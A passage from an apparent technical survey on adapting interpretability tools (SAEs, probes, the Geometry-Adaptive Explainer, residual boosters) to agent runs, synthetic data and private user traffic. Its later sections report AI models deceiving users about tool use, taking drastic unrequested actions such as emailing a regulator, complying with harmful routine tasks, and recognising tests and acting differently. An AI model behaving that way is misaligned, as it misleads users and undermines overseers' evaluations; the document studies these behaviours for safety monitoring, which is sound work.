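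Averaging removes details that vary from token to token and keeps what the tokens have in common. In one example where the model answered a number puzzle incorrectly, the ordinary SAE's top latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. When Claude compared lists of latent descriptions for 2,000 turns, it judged the turn-averaged list more complete than the ordinary SAE's strongest latents 80% of the time. Ordinary latents were better for telling turns apart. Given ten texts, Claude identified the right one 95% of the time from the ordinary SAE's strongest latents and 74% of the time from the turn-averaged ones. The preference for turn-averaged descriptions depends somewhat on the judge, since it didn't appear in one of the four judging setups the researchers tried.

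Der and colleagues also applied the SAEs to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training turn. The turn-averaged latents still picked out the main topics, but the researchers present only two documents, which they selected from about 50.

Changing the speaker had a clearer effect. Turn-averaged SAEs trained only on assistant turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on user turns. Adding user turns to the training data removed most of the difference. None of these SAEs were trained on tool outputs, which differ from assistant turns at least as much as user messages do, so a team should expect a similar gap on tool outputs in agent runs until it trains on them too.

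### What truncation, subsampling and averaging lose

If a team truncates each 60,000-token run to its first 8,000 tokens, the dictionary never trains on the later decisions. If the team passes only the last 8,000 tokens to the model, the remaining activations also change, because the model no longer has the developer's instructions. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that the long instructions in an agent's prompt create a general tendency to call tools, which some user requests then suppress. Truncating the instructions would remove part of the decision that the interpretability tool is meant to explain. Giving the model the full run and discarding activations afterwards is safer.

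Subsampling keeps activations exactly as the model computed them in the full run, but it can miss short events. A random 1% sample of tokens has an 18% chance of including at least one token from a 20-token injection. Choosing positions in advance has a similar weakness. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which trains probes to detect faulty tool calls, saves storage by keeping only the final token's activation from every fifth layer. That may be enough for a probe with one known target, but a dictionary trained on the same data would learn nothing about the tokens where the model first processed the relevant information.

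Averaging includes every token but dilutes brief signals, much like the linear probe in the Gemini study. If an injection adds a component of size 10 to each of 20 tokens in a 20,000-token tool output, the average contains a component of size 0.01. Averaging also loses the order of events within the turn. It works better for behavior that continues through much of a run. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used total counts of latent activations to find that agents rewarded for sending messages had begun to send duplicates, and then to write duplicate diary entries that earned no reward. For short events, a team can average over shorter spans. With 200-token spans, the same injection would leave a component of size 1 if it fell within a single span.

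A team can postpone the choice by storing the text of each run and recomputing activations when it needs them. Stored as token IDs, a 60,000-token run takes up about 240 KB, compared with 860 MB for one layer of activations. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* collected its data in a similar way, generating all the responses first and then passing them through the model again to record its internal state. With this approach, each new analysis requires another pass over the full run, and the team must keep the exact model version and chat template that produced it.

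## Adapting an existing dictionary to new activations

Training a dictionary on long agent runs takes a lot of compute, so a team that already has a web-trained dictionary may prefer to adapt it. Lim and colleagues propose the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), which does this in seconds using about 2,000 activations and no further training. The method is based on a geometric account of why dictionaries become less accurate on new text.

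### How new text rotates the main directions

Lim and colleagues start with the second-moment matrix of the activations, M = E[x xᵀ], where x is the activation that the dictionary reconstructs. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the average squared size of the activations along it. They take the r directions with the largest eigenvalues and call the space these span the active subspace. They find the dictionary's main subspace in a similar way, from the r strongest directions in its decoder.

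A projector is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside a subspace and removes the rest. The faithfulness gap Δ is the distance between the projector for the new text's active subspace, P_new, and the dictionary's projector, P_dec:

```
Δ = ‖P_new − P_dec‖_F
```

The subscript F means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Δ is 0 when the subspaces are identical and √(2r) when they are perpendicular, which is about 11.3 for r = 64.

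Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first concerns a dictionary whose main subspace matches that of its training text, P_old. Its gap can be large only if M changes a lot relative to γ_old, the difference between the rth and (r+1)th eigenvalues of M_old. The second bound relates the gap to L(P), the average squared error from replacing each new activation with its projection:

```
‖P_new − P_old‖_F  ≤  (2/γ_old) · ‖M_new − M_old‖_F

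(γ_new/2) · Δ²  ≤  L(P_dec) − L(P_new)  ≤  ((λ_max − λ_min)/2) · Δ²
```

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new. P_new gives the lowest error possible with r directions, so the middle term is the error that a better choice of subspace could remove.

In two dimensions with r = 1, suppose web activations have an average squared size of 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis, so the dictionary keeps the horizontal axis. In conversations, the same pattern is rotated by 30 degrees, so Δ = √2 × sin 30° ≈ 0.71. Projecting the new activations onto the horizontal axis gives an average squared error of 3, while the best axis gives 1. The excess error is 2, and because there are only two eigenvalues, both sides of the second bound also equal 2. The first bound gives 1.41, which is twice the true Δ and no lower than the largest possible Δ.

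### Whether the gap measures faithfulness

The gap is a poor guide to which text a dictionary handles badly. For GPT-2 Small's transcoder, the gap was 5.9 on training text, 6.2 on newer web pages, 9.8 on financial filings and 10.0 on prompts that induce hallucinations. Yet the transcoder damaged the model's predictions less on the filings than on the newer pages. Pythia-1.4B's transcoder had its smallest gap on training text, where its normalized comprehensiveness (nComp) was also lowest.

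One reason is that the second bound covers the error from projecting onto r directions, not the dictionary's actual error. GPT-2 Small's transcoder has 24,576 latents in a space of 768 dimensions, so it can reconstruct much more than its 64 strongest directions. The first bound also assumes that the dictionary matches its training text, which was far from true for the SAEs. GPT-2 Small's SAE had a gap of 9.8 on its own training text, so the two subspaces overlapped by only about 26%.

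Lim and colleagues use the size of the activations to identify the active subspace, which they describe as the directions the model uses. But directions with large activations can matter little to the output. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, added small vectors of equal length to GPT-2 Small's final-layer activations and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Vectors along the eight directions of highest variance changed them by 0.12 on average, random vectors by 0.56, and vectors along directions chosen for their effect on the output by 6.0. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after an early block, but keeping only those two ruined the model's predictions.

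The model may still need the largest direction. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a single direction holds about 96% to 97% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Setting GPT-2's activations along this direction to their overall average raised cross-entropy from 3.93 to 4.73, but setting them to the average for each token position raised it only in the third decimal place. GPT-2 therefore needs this component, but most of what it needs depends on token position, not on the text's content. Excluding the first token reduces the direction's share of the variance to about 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama, but Pythia's stays at 92%. A team that estimates M should therefore exclude start tokens and check whether one direction still holds most of the variance.

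### How the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer works

GAE first estimates M from a sample of the new text and takes its top r directions, the columns of U_new. It then rotates the decoder onto them:

```
W_rot = U_new · T · U_decᵀ · W_dec
```

U_decᵀ W_dec expresses each latent's direction in terms of the dictionary's r main directions, the columns of U_dec, and discards any part that lies outside them. T is an r-by-r rotation chosen to keep the new decoder as close as possible to the old one. Finding T is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.

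The second step refits the decoder W and its bias b to 2,048 activations by ridge regression, which is least squares with penalties:

```
minimize   mean ‖x − W f(x) − b‖²
           + λ_geom ‖(I − P_new) W‖²_F
           + λ_pres ‖W − W_rot‖²_F
```

The first penalty discourages directions outside the new active subspace, and the second discourages changes from the rotated decoder. The encoder stays fixed, so every latent fires on the same tokens and with the same strength as before. Fixing the encoder also gives the regression an exact solution.

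Lim and colleagues tested each step separately on GPT-2 Small's transcoder with the hallucination prompts, using r = 32:

| Decoder | Faithfulness gap | nComp |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotation and refit | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the explanations much worse, probably because it confined all 24,576 latents to 32 dimensions. A smaller gap therefore does not guarantee a more faithful dictionary. The refit alone, which is ordinary regression, provided about half of the full method's gain in nComp and 90% of its improvement in cross-entropy. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not predict whether nComp will rise or fall.

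The small sample is a problem for rare latents. If a latent never fires in the sample, the regression formula leaves it with the direction the rotation gave it. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has an 81% chance of not firing in 2,048 activations. For GPT-2 Small's transcoder, Lim and colleagues used r = 32 on the hallucination prompts, 8 on newer web pages and 4 on the filings. On the filings, every latent that didn't fire in the sample would end up in the same four-dimensional space, where many would be hard to tell apart. This would barely affect an average score, but it could mislead an auditor looking for rare behavior.

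### Residual boosters

A residual booster, like the second SAE in the textbook experiment on Gemma 2B, is trained only on what an existing dictionary misses. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called SAE Boost. It takes the activation x and predicts x − x̂, where x̂ is the existing dictionary's reconstruction. The prediction is then added to x̂. SAE Boost has no decoder bias, so it changes nothing on tokens where none of its latents fire. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to a chain of SAEs, each trained on the error left by the previous one.

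Koriagin and colleagues trained boosters on a billion tokens from each new domain. Each booster had 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token. The table gives explained variance for an SAE on Qwen2.5-7B, adapted from educational web pages to United Nations debates.

| Method | UN debates | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.693 | 0.719 |
| Booster | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| 1,024 new latents added to the old SAE | 0.774 | 0.716 |
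| Finetuning the whole SAE | 0.850 | 0.515 |

The finetuned SAE reconstructed the UN debates best but lost much of its accuracy on web pages. A team can also combine several boosters. With boosters for chemistry, Russian and UN debates all active, explained variance was still 0.770 on the debates and 0.715 on web pages.

Unlike GAE, a booster has its own encoder and can learn new concepts. For example, one chemistry latent fired on oxygen in chemical contexts, while the most similar latents in the original SAE were about numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. But boosters trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on web pages by up to 31%, and this interference became negligible only after about 200 million tokens.

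### Comparing costs and scores

Lim and colleagues compared GAE with finetuning on the new text, retraining from scratch on the new text, a residual booster, and retraining on text that the model itself generates. The scores below are for transcoders on the hallucination prompts. Each pair of times or scores lists GPT-2 Small first and Pythia-1.4B second.

| Method | Training data | Time on one GPU | nComp | Cross-entropy change |
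|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | none | 0.737 / 1.021 | 0.0473 / 0.0354 |
| Finetuning | 5M tokens | 2 min / 12 min | 0.579 / 1.502 | 0.0105 / 0.0280 |
| Retraining | 100M tokens | 39 min / 4 h | 0.528 / 1.393 | 0.2763 / 0.0305 |
| Residual booster | 100M tokens | 39 min / 4 h | 0.921 / 1.530 | 0.0212 / 0.0283 |
| Retraining on the model's own text | 100M tokens | 39 min / 4 h | 0.740 / 1.171 | 0.0586 / 0.0307 |
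| GAE | about 2,000 activations | 0.5 s / 2.9 s | 0.963 / 1.693 | 0.0014 / 0.0276 |

GAE also had the best scores in most of the other comparisons, including those with SAEs. The exceptions were close. On newer web pages, for example, finetuning damaged Pythia's predictions slightly less than GAE did, and retraining Pythia's SAE gave a slightly higher nComp.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Retraining GPT-2 Small's transcoder on hallucination prompts increased the cross-entropy change almost sixfold. A transcoder trained on the test distribution should do better than that, so this baseline was probably poorly trained. The booster was trained on only 100 million tokens, a tenth of what Koriagin and colleagues used. Lim and colleagues trained each baseline with a single seed and report no error bars for the main scores.

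They also chose GAE's settings separately for each model and kind of text, using nComp and cross-entropy on held-out examples. With the settings chosen for GPT-2 Small's SAE, GAE skipped the refit and rotated the decoder with r = 512. The times in the table exclude this search. Their transcoder grid has 175 combinations of r and the two penalties, so trying them all would take about three hours at a minute per evaluation.

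The result can also depend strongly on the sample. For GPT-2 Small's transcoder on the hallucination prompts, doubling the sample from 2,048 to 4,096 activations raised the cross-entropy change from 0.0014 to 0.0121, which is worse than finetuning. With 8,192 activations, the change fell to 0.0018. This jump suggests that the very low figure in the table is partly due to luck.

GAE improved nComp even without a shift. On held-out text from the original training corpora, it raised the transcoders' scores from 1.011 to 1.109 for GPT-2 Small and from 0.746 to 0.820 for Pythia. Lim and colleagues attribute this to small differences between samples of the same corpus. But fitting the quirks of one sample should not help much on other prompts, so the refit may be correcting flaws the original decoder already had. In that case, part of the gain on new text is unrelated to the shift.

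The gain was small on a larger model. For a public Llama Scope SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, tested only on the hallucination prompts, GAE raised nComp from 0.789 to 0.794 and reduced the cross-entropy change from 0.065 to 0.060. Finetuning reached 0.791 and 0.061. Without error bars, the differences between GAE and finetuning are too small to rank them. GAE was much faster, taking about 30 seconds compared with almost five and a half hours for finetuning.

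### What a fixed encoder cannot detect

In the toy model from the first section, the SAE had latents for two coordinates, but half of the conversation tokens had an extra 2 in a third coordinate. Explained variance was 87.5% on web text and 66.7% on conversations. Suppose a team refits the decoder and bias on conversations without any penalties. Lengthening both latents' directions by one third corrects for shrinkage, so the first two coordinates are reconstructed exactly. The latents' strengths carry no information about the third coordinate, so the refit can only add that coordinate's average, 1, to every token's reconstruction.

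The mean squared error falls from 3 to 1, and explained variance rises to 88.9%, higher than on web text. But the dictionary still cannot show which tokens have the extra component. If that component marks text the model wrote, or a request for help with a crime, no latent detects it, and the better score hides this. A team that needs to detect new concepts has to train an encoder, either in a booster or by finetuning the dictionary as described for chat data.

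*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) provides some evidence for focusing on the decoder. It tested SAEs on new combinations of familiar concepts, in experiments where the true directions were known. Replacing the encoder with a separate search for the best latents on each input worked almost perfectly with the true directions, but did not solve the problem with the SAE's learned directions. The learned directions were therefore the larger obstacle. However, GAE corrects them using the old encoder's output, so that encoder's mistakes would affect the correction.

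### Whether old labels still fit

Researchers usually label a latent by reading the text on which it fires. GAE changes a latent's effect on the output but not when it fires. For a prompt whose next word was "American", Lim and colleagues measured how much more three latents favored nationalities than unrelated nouns. The total rose from −0.55 to +1.39 after adaptation, so the latents together switched from favoring unrelated nouns to favoring nationalities, even though they fired just as strongly as before.

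This example overstates how well the method works because the researchers chose the latents by their effect in the adapted dictionary. They also ran a fairer test, choosing latents for nationalities, first names and professions from the original dictionary and checking them on new prompts. In that test, the average effect for nationalities rose only from 1.31 to 1.39. Across the three groups, about 4% to 7% of the individual effects changed sign. These are common concepts, and labels for rare latents may stay accurate less often.

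Finetuning can also change when a latent fires. In their work on model diffing, Bricken and colleagues finetuned a dictionary of about 256,000 latents on text containing the phrase "I HATE YOU". Some latents rotated far from their old directions, and one of them now fired on the word "HATE" but also on an unrelated "my" in a poem. After finetuning, a team can likewise compare each latent's old and new directions and relabel the latents that moved most. A booster avoids this problem for the old latents, but the latents it adds need labels.

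Adapting the dictionary may not be enough if the model has changed. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) tests for this by applying a frozen SAE and a finetuned copy to each new version of a model. If the finetuned copy restores the lost accuracy, the old dictionary was merely out of date. If it doesn't, the model's representations have changed in a way that adapting the dictionary cannot correct for.

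### Using these methods on agent traffic

Neither Lim and colleagues nor Koriagin and colleagues tested agent runs, where the choice of activations may matter more than it does for web pages or filings. In the earlier example of a 60,000-token run, 5% of tokens were action tokens and one in 1,500 came just before a tool call. A random sample of 2,048 activations from such runs would contain about 100 from action tokens and one or two from just before a call. Tool outputs would largely determine both M and the refit. Sampling by role has the same trade-off here as in dictionary training. A team could instead fit a separate decoder for each kind of token, since each fit takes seconds, but a latent's effect would then depend on the kind of token it fires on.

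## Synthetic conversations and agent runs

A team needs examples of agent traffic, or of any other kind of traffic, to adapt an interpretability tool to it. Most outside researchers have no access to real conversations, and companies that hold them are often not allowed to train on them. Both groups can instead use synthetic data, which is text that a language model writes for the purpose. It ranges from text a model produces without a prompt to full agent runs with simulated tools.

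### Text written without a prompt

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs using only text that the language model itself had generated. They prompted the model with just the start-of-text token and trained the SAE on its activations. They argue that web text, unlike the model's own output, may contain material the model never learned to handle, so an SAE trained on it may learn latents that reflect the dataset more than the model.

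The team used about 100 million tokens for most models, and a single consumer graphics card was enough to train the SAEs. They trained two SAEs with different random seeds on each dataset and counted shared latents much as Paulo and Belrose had. In Pythia 2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29% of latents when trained on the model's own text, and 13% to 22% when trained on three instruction datasets. But ordinary web text from the Pile gave a higher share than self-generated text in all five models the team compared this way, such as 22% against 18% for Llama 3.2 3B.

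Other tests favored self-generated text, but not by much. "Fake" latents fire on more than 10% of random token sequences and so probably have no specific meaning. Self-generated text produced fewer of them in five of seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced about 68 out of 16,384 latents, compared with 88 for The Pile. Classifiers trained on the SAEs' reconstructions were most accurate with self-generated text in 12 of 18 comparisons, but in one of these the margin was 68.89% to 68.88%.

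Text sampled this way also has a narrow range of openings. Gemma 2B's samples began with only 0.4% of the tokens in its vocabulary, or about 1,000 out of 256,000. Cho and colleagues suggest choosing the first token uniformly at random from the vocabulary, or sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

They tested no chat models. Given the header of a user turn, a chat model could also write the user's message, but the imitation may be poor because chat training usually excludes user messages from the loss. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, retraining GPT-2 Small's transcoder on the model's own text brought almost no gain.

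### New replies to public prompts

Prompts from real people add variety that unprompted text lacks. A team can take public prompts and have the current model write new replies, as McDougall and colleagues did for Gemma Scope 2. Each example requires generating one reply, and the team can remove duplicate prompts beforehand.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how closely such data resembles current use. They wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, for example by deceiving users about its use of tools. For each of three GPT-5 models, they regenerated the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had another model grade the replies. The predicted rates differed from the production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average. With prompts from recent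 ChatGPT traffic, the factor was 1.75.

These errors are in the rate of misbehavior, not in faithfulness, but they suggest that old public prompts can stand in for common chat requests. The setting in which the model replies can matter more than the choice of prompts. The team's largest error for GPT-5.4, made with recent ChatGPT prompts, was in predicting how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but production had 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between their sampling setup and production. Without those differences, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. A team that regenerates replies should therefore copy the product's system prompt and tools.

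### Conversations written to a plan

Neither method guarantees enough examples of a particular risk. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) needed thousands of examples to train probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that might lead to serious harm. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, a few obvious words in each one gave away the stakes.

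They therefore split the work into stages. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, type of user and kind of impact. In one pair about schools and the environment, a class discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, in a given tone, length, language and style. Finally, it scored each message for stakes and its own confidence. The researchers dropped messages that scored 4 to 7 out of 10 for stakes or below 8 for confidence. They also removed messages dominated by words that gave away the stakes, which they found with a classifier that uses only word counts.

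Generating about 8,000 messages took around three hours. The plan had over 40 topics, 14 types of user and 17 kinds of impact, giving more than 9,500 combinations before counting tone or language, so the messages cannot cover them all. At about 99 tokens each, the messages total some 800,000 tokens, or 0.2% of the text used for each SAE in the refusal experiment. That is enough to train a probe, or to oversample one topic in a dictionary's training mixture, but far too little to train a dictionary.

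Duplicates are harder to remove from synthetic data than from chat logs. A generator usually rewords a situation when it repeats it, so a search for repeated 20-word sequences would miss most repeats. A team can instead limit the number of messages per situation. It should also keep all messages from the same situation together, in either the training set or the test set.

### From synthetic training data to real text

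McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six outside datasets, including medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts about mental health. The mean AUROC was 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. One of the six, a collection of tool-use conversations, is also synthetic.

An AUROC of 0.916 still leaves many errors at a practical threshold. With thresholds set to flag 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, then out of a million conversations the probe would flag 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and about 10,000 low-stakes ones. The researchers recommend using probes as a first filter before a more compute-intensive monitor.

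The test sets are also easier than real traffic, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases from them too. GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned to predict what GPT-4o would label high-stakes. But human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (78%).

Some patterns in the generator's writing carried over to the probe. The word-count classifier labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly, relying on words such as "crisis" for high stakes and "delightful" or "whiskers" for low. The probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

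A little data from the target setting helped considerably. Finetuning the synthetic-trained probe on just 32 labeled examples from a test dataset's development split improved it, and with more examples it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Even with 256 examples, training on the synthetic data first worked better than training on the examples alone.

Some companies cannot add even a few real examples to the training data. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents without training on customers' personal information. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained detectors entirely on synthetic messages in English and Japanese. Goodfire then tested them on similar synthetic messages, on a mixture that included messages written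 to match the format and proportions of production data, and on real messages from Rakuten.

Probes on the latents of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B kept their recall on real messages much better than probes on the model's original activations. This was unexpected because Smith and colleagues had found that SAE probes generalized less well. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including the Japanese text, a larger shift between training and test data, and a task that classifies each token instead of a whole prompt. The SAE had also been trained on real English and Japanese web text, which may have made up for some of what the synthetic messages lacked.

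The SAE probe scored 96% on F1, which combines precision and recall, while prompting the same Llama model scored 51%. The probe cost 10 to 500 times less than larger prompted models with comparable performance. However, a small language model fine-tuned on the task with synthetic data matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal information, and beat them when partial matches counted. Good transfer therefore doesn't require an SAE. The advantage of an SAE for Rakuten, which deployed the probes, is that adding a probe for another kind of information costs little.

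### Agent runs with simulated tools

Synthetic agent runs need tool outputs as well as messages. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, plays the user, and invents the result of every tool call that the model under test makes. Dangerous actions therefore do no damage, and the auditor can create situations that are rare in deployment, but the invented outputs may not be convincing.

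*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to make evaluations more realistic. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each action, and a copy of the model under test criticizes their realism. The auditor revises each version twice, and the copy picks the most realistic result. The other method runs the model under test inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine.

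The team scored the audits by showing the model under test a finished audit and a real transcript and asking it which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time.

| Model under test | Ordinary audits win | Audits with critique refinement win |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

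On coding scenarios, using the real coding agent raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21% but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%. Combining the methods worked best for every model. Critique refinement used roughly the same resources as extending each audit from 30 auditor turns to 235. It also made audits follow their intended scenarios less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, where the score for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73. A team that simulates examples of a rare risk should check that the risk is still present after the revisions.

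For OpenAI's method, Williams and colleagues started instead with about 120,000 real coding runs by the company's employees. They had a newer model redo the final turn of each run while another model simulated the tools. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only network services. They then showed a model the real and simulated endings and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them.

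This is almost exactly chance, but the researchers had tuned the simulator against the same judge, which they strengthened along the way. They simulated only one turn, so errors could not build up over a long run. A team without real runs cannot use the method.

### Training a classifier to test realism

A team with a modest sample of real traffic can train a classifier to separate it from synthetic data, then measure the accuracy on held-out examples, half of them real. The accuracy has a precise meaning:

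```
best possible accuracy = ½ · (1 + TV)

|average score on real − average score on synthetic| ≤ TV
```

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The second line holds for any score between 0 and 1, such as a probe's false positive rate. If no classifier could exceed 52% accuracy, TV would be at most 0.04, and the false positive rate on real traffic would be within 4 percentage points of the synthetic estimate.

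The team only knows the accuracy of the classifier it trained, though, and a better one might be much more accurate. An accuracy of 75% proves that TV is at least 0.5, but TV could still be large if the accuracy is 52%. The test also barely detects rare content. If one real conversation in 1,000 asks for help with a crime, and the synthetic data has no such requests but matches the rest perfectly, the best possible accuracy is 50.05%.

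A classifier's high accuracy may reflect only differences in length or format. McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic messages averaged 99 tokens and the tool-use conversations averaged 804, so a classifier could separate most of them by length alone. Matching length and format first makes the result more informative. A team can also train the classifier on activations from the layer that the interpretability tool reads, since differences that don't appear there cannot affect the tool.

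### Whether the model can tell

If the model under study recognizes synthetic data as a test, it may behave differently than in deployment. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts of its own runs as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of runs from each group of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The rate for transcripts in which GPT-5.2 had regenerated replies to real prompts was much closer to the production rate.

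Comparisons like this need similar tasks on both sides. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) contains 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Agent runs make up 24% of the evaluation transcripts and 44% of the deployment transcripts. A judge that labeled every agent run "deployment" and every chat "evaluation" would therefore be right 62% of the time without detecting any signs of a test. Chats and agent runs need separate scores for this reason.

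Even within coding, a model may recognize a test from the task or from the environment. To separate the two, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) summarized tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code and ran them in the institute's evaluation software. Ahlqvist and colleagues similarly started audits with the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code transcripts. With either improvement alone, the audits still won less than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so much of the difference comes from the simulated environment.

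Even if a model can identify a test when asked, it may not have represented the task as a test while working on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such representations in Claude Opus 4.6 with their activation verbalizer. They used it to describe the activations at 50 tokens sampled from each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested.

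They flagged 2 of 50 internal Claude Code transcripts (4%), and both were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% for claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to their use in training.

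The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. One four-option chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

These percentages are useful for comparing datasets, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. Because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the rate is sensitive to the number of tokens sampled. If the descriptions were independent, flagging 26% of transcripts would correspond to flagging only 0.6% of descriptions. Sampling can also miss a brief suspicion. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model stated its suspicion. The 4% baseline is also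 uncertain, since 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%.

### What synthetic data still lacks

Real users vary in ways that a planned grid doesn't cover. The high-stakes probe raised false alarms on short social media posts such as "What's the schedule?", which lacked the context that GPT-4o wrote into its messages. Those messages were also all single turns, so the probe could not learn from them how stakes develop over a conversation. More data from the same generator would not fix this, and would give more weight to its stylistic patterns, such as the academic formatting that led to errors in the bioweapons classifiers.

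Less realistic simulations also elicit different behavior. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. In the more realistic audits of Ahlqvist and colleagues, it raised its concerns through the channels it had been given. More worryingly, Sonnet 4.6, which had refused when ordinary audits announced the harm openly, often complied when the harm was part of routine work. A dictionary trained on the ordinary audits would get many examples of refusal and few of this kind of compliance.

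If all the examples of misbehavior come from simulations and all the harmless examples come from real traffic, a probe can separate them by detecting whether the model thinks it is being tested. The probe would then score well in validation on the same mixture but miss misbehavior in deployment. To avoid this, a team should also generate harmless runs in the same simulator, with the same tools and system prompts, and check that the probe can still distinguish them from the misbehavior.

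## Using real user traffic while protecting privacy

Real traffic contains the vague requests, pasted documents and false starts that simulations lack. It also contains medical histories, source code and business plans that users did not write for researchers to read. A team can use this traffic in five ways, which differ in how much of each conversation researchers receive and whose conversations are missing.

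| Route | What researchers receive | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Donated public logs | Text without identifiers | People unwilling to publish their chats, most agent users |
| Staff usage | Full agent runs, including code | Everyone outside the company |
| Users who allow training | Text without identifiers | People who opt out, most business customers |
| Automated aggregation | Category descriptions and counts | Rare uses and often business customers |
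| Computing in place | Totals or alerts | Customers whose contracts forbid it |

### Public logs and staff runs

Contributors to WildChat had to agree to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined where OpenAI's WildChat-based predictions of misbehavior fail. About 67% of their sample had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For six kinds of misbehavior linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. This suggests that WildChat is a poor substitute for agent traffic, though a few extreme cases may account for much of that figure.

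Public collections also differ from one another. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested what models can and will do.

Staff usage can supply the missing agent runs. OpenAI, for example, replayed employee coding runs with simulated tools, using only runs for which it had the complete state of the code. Staff runs are a good source of tool outputs and long contexts. But a company's engineers work on a limited set of projects and rarely try to misuse the model, so their runs probably contain few attacks or beginner mistakes.

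### What the data terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules for consumers and businesses. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out or uses Temporary Chat. It does not train on data from its business products or API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's consumer product moved from opt-in to opt-out consent in September 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their data for up to five years.

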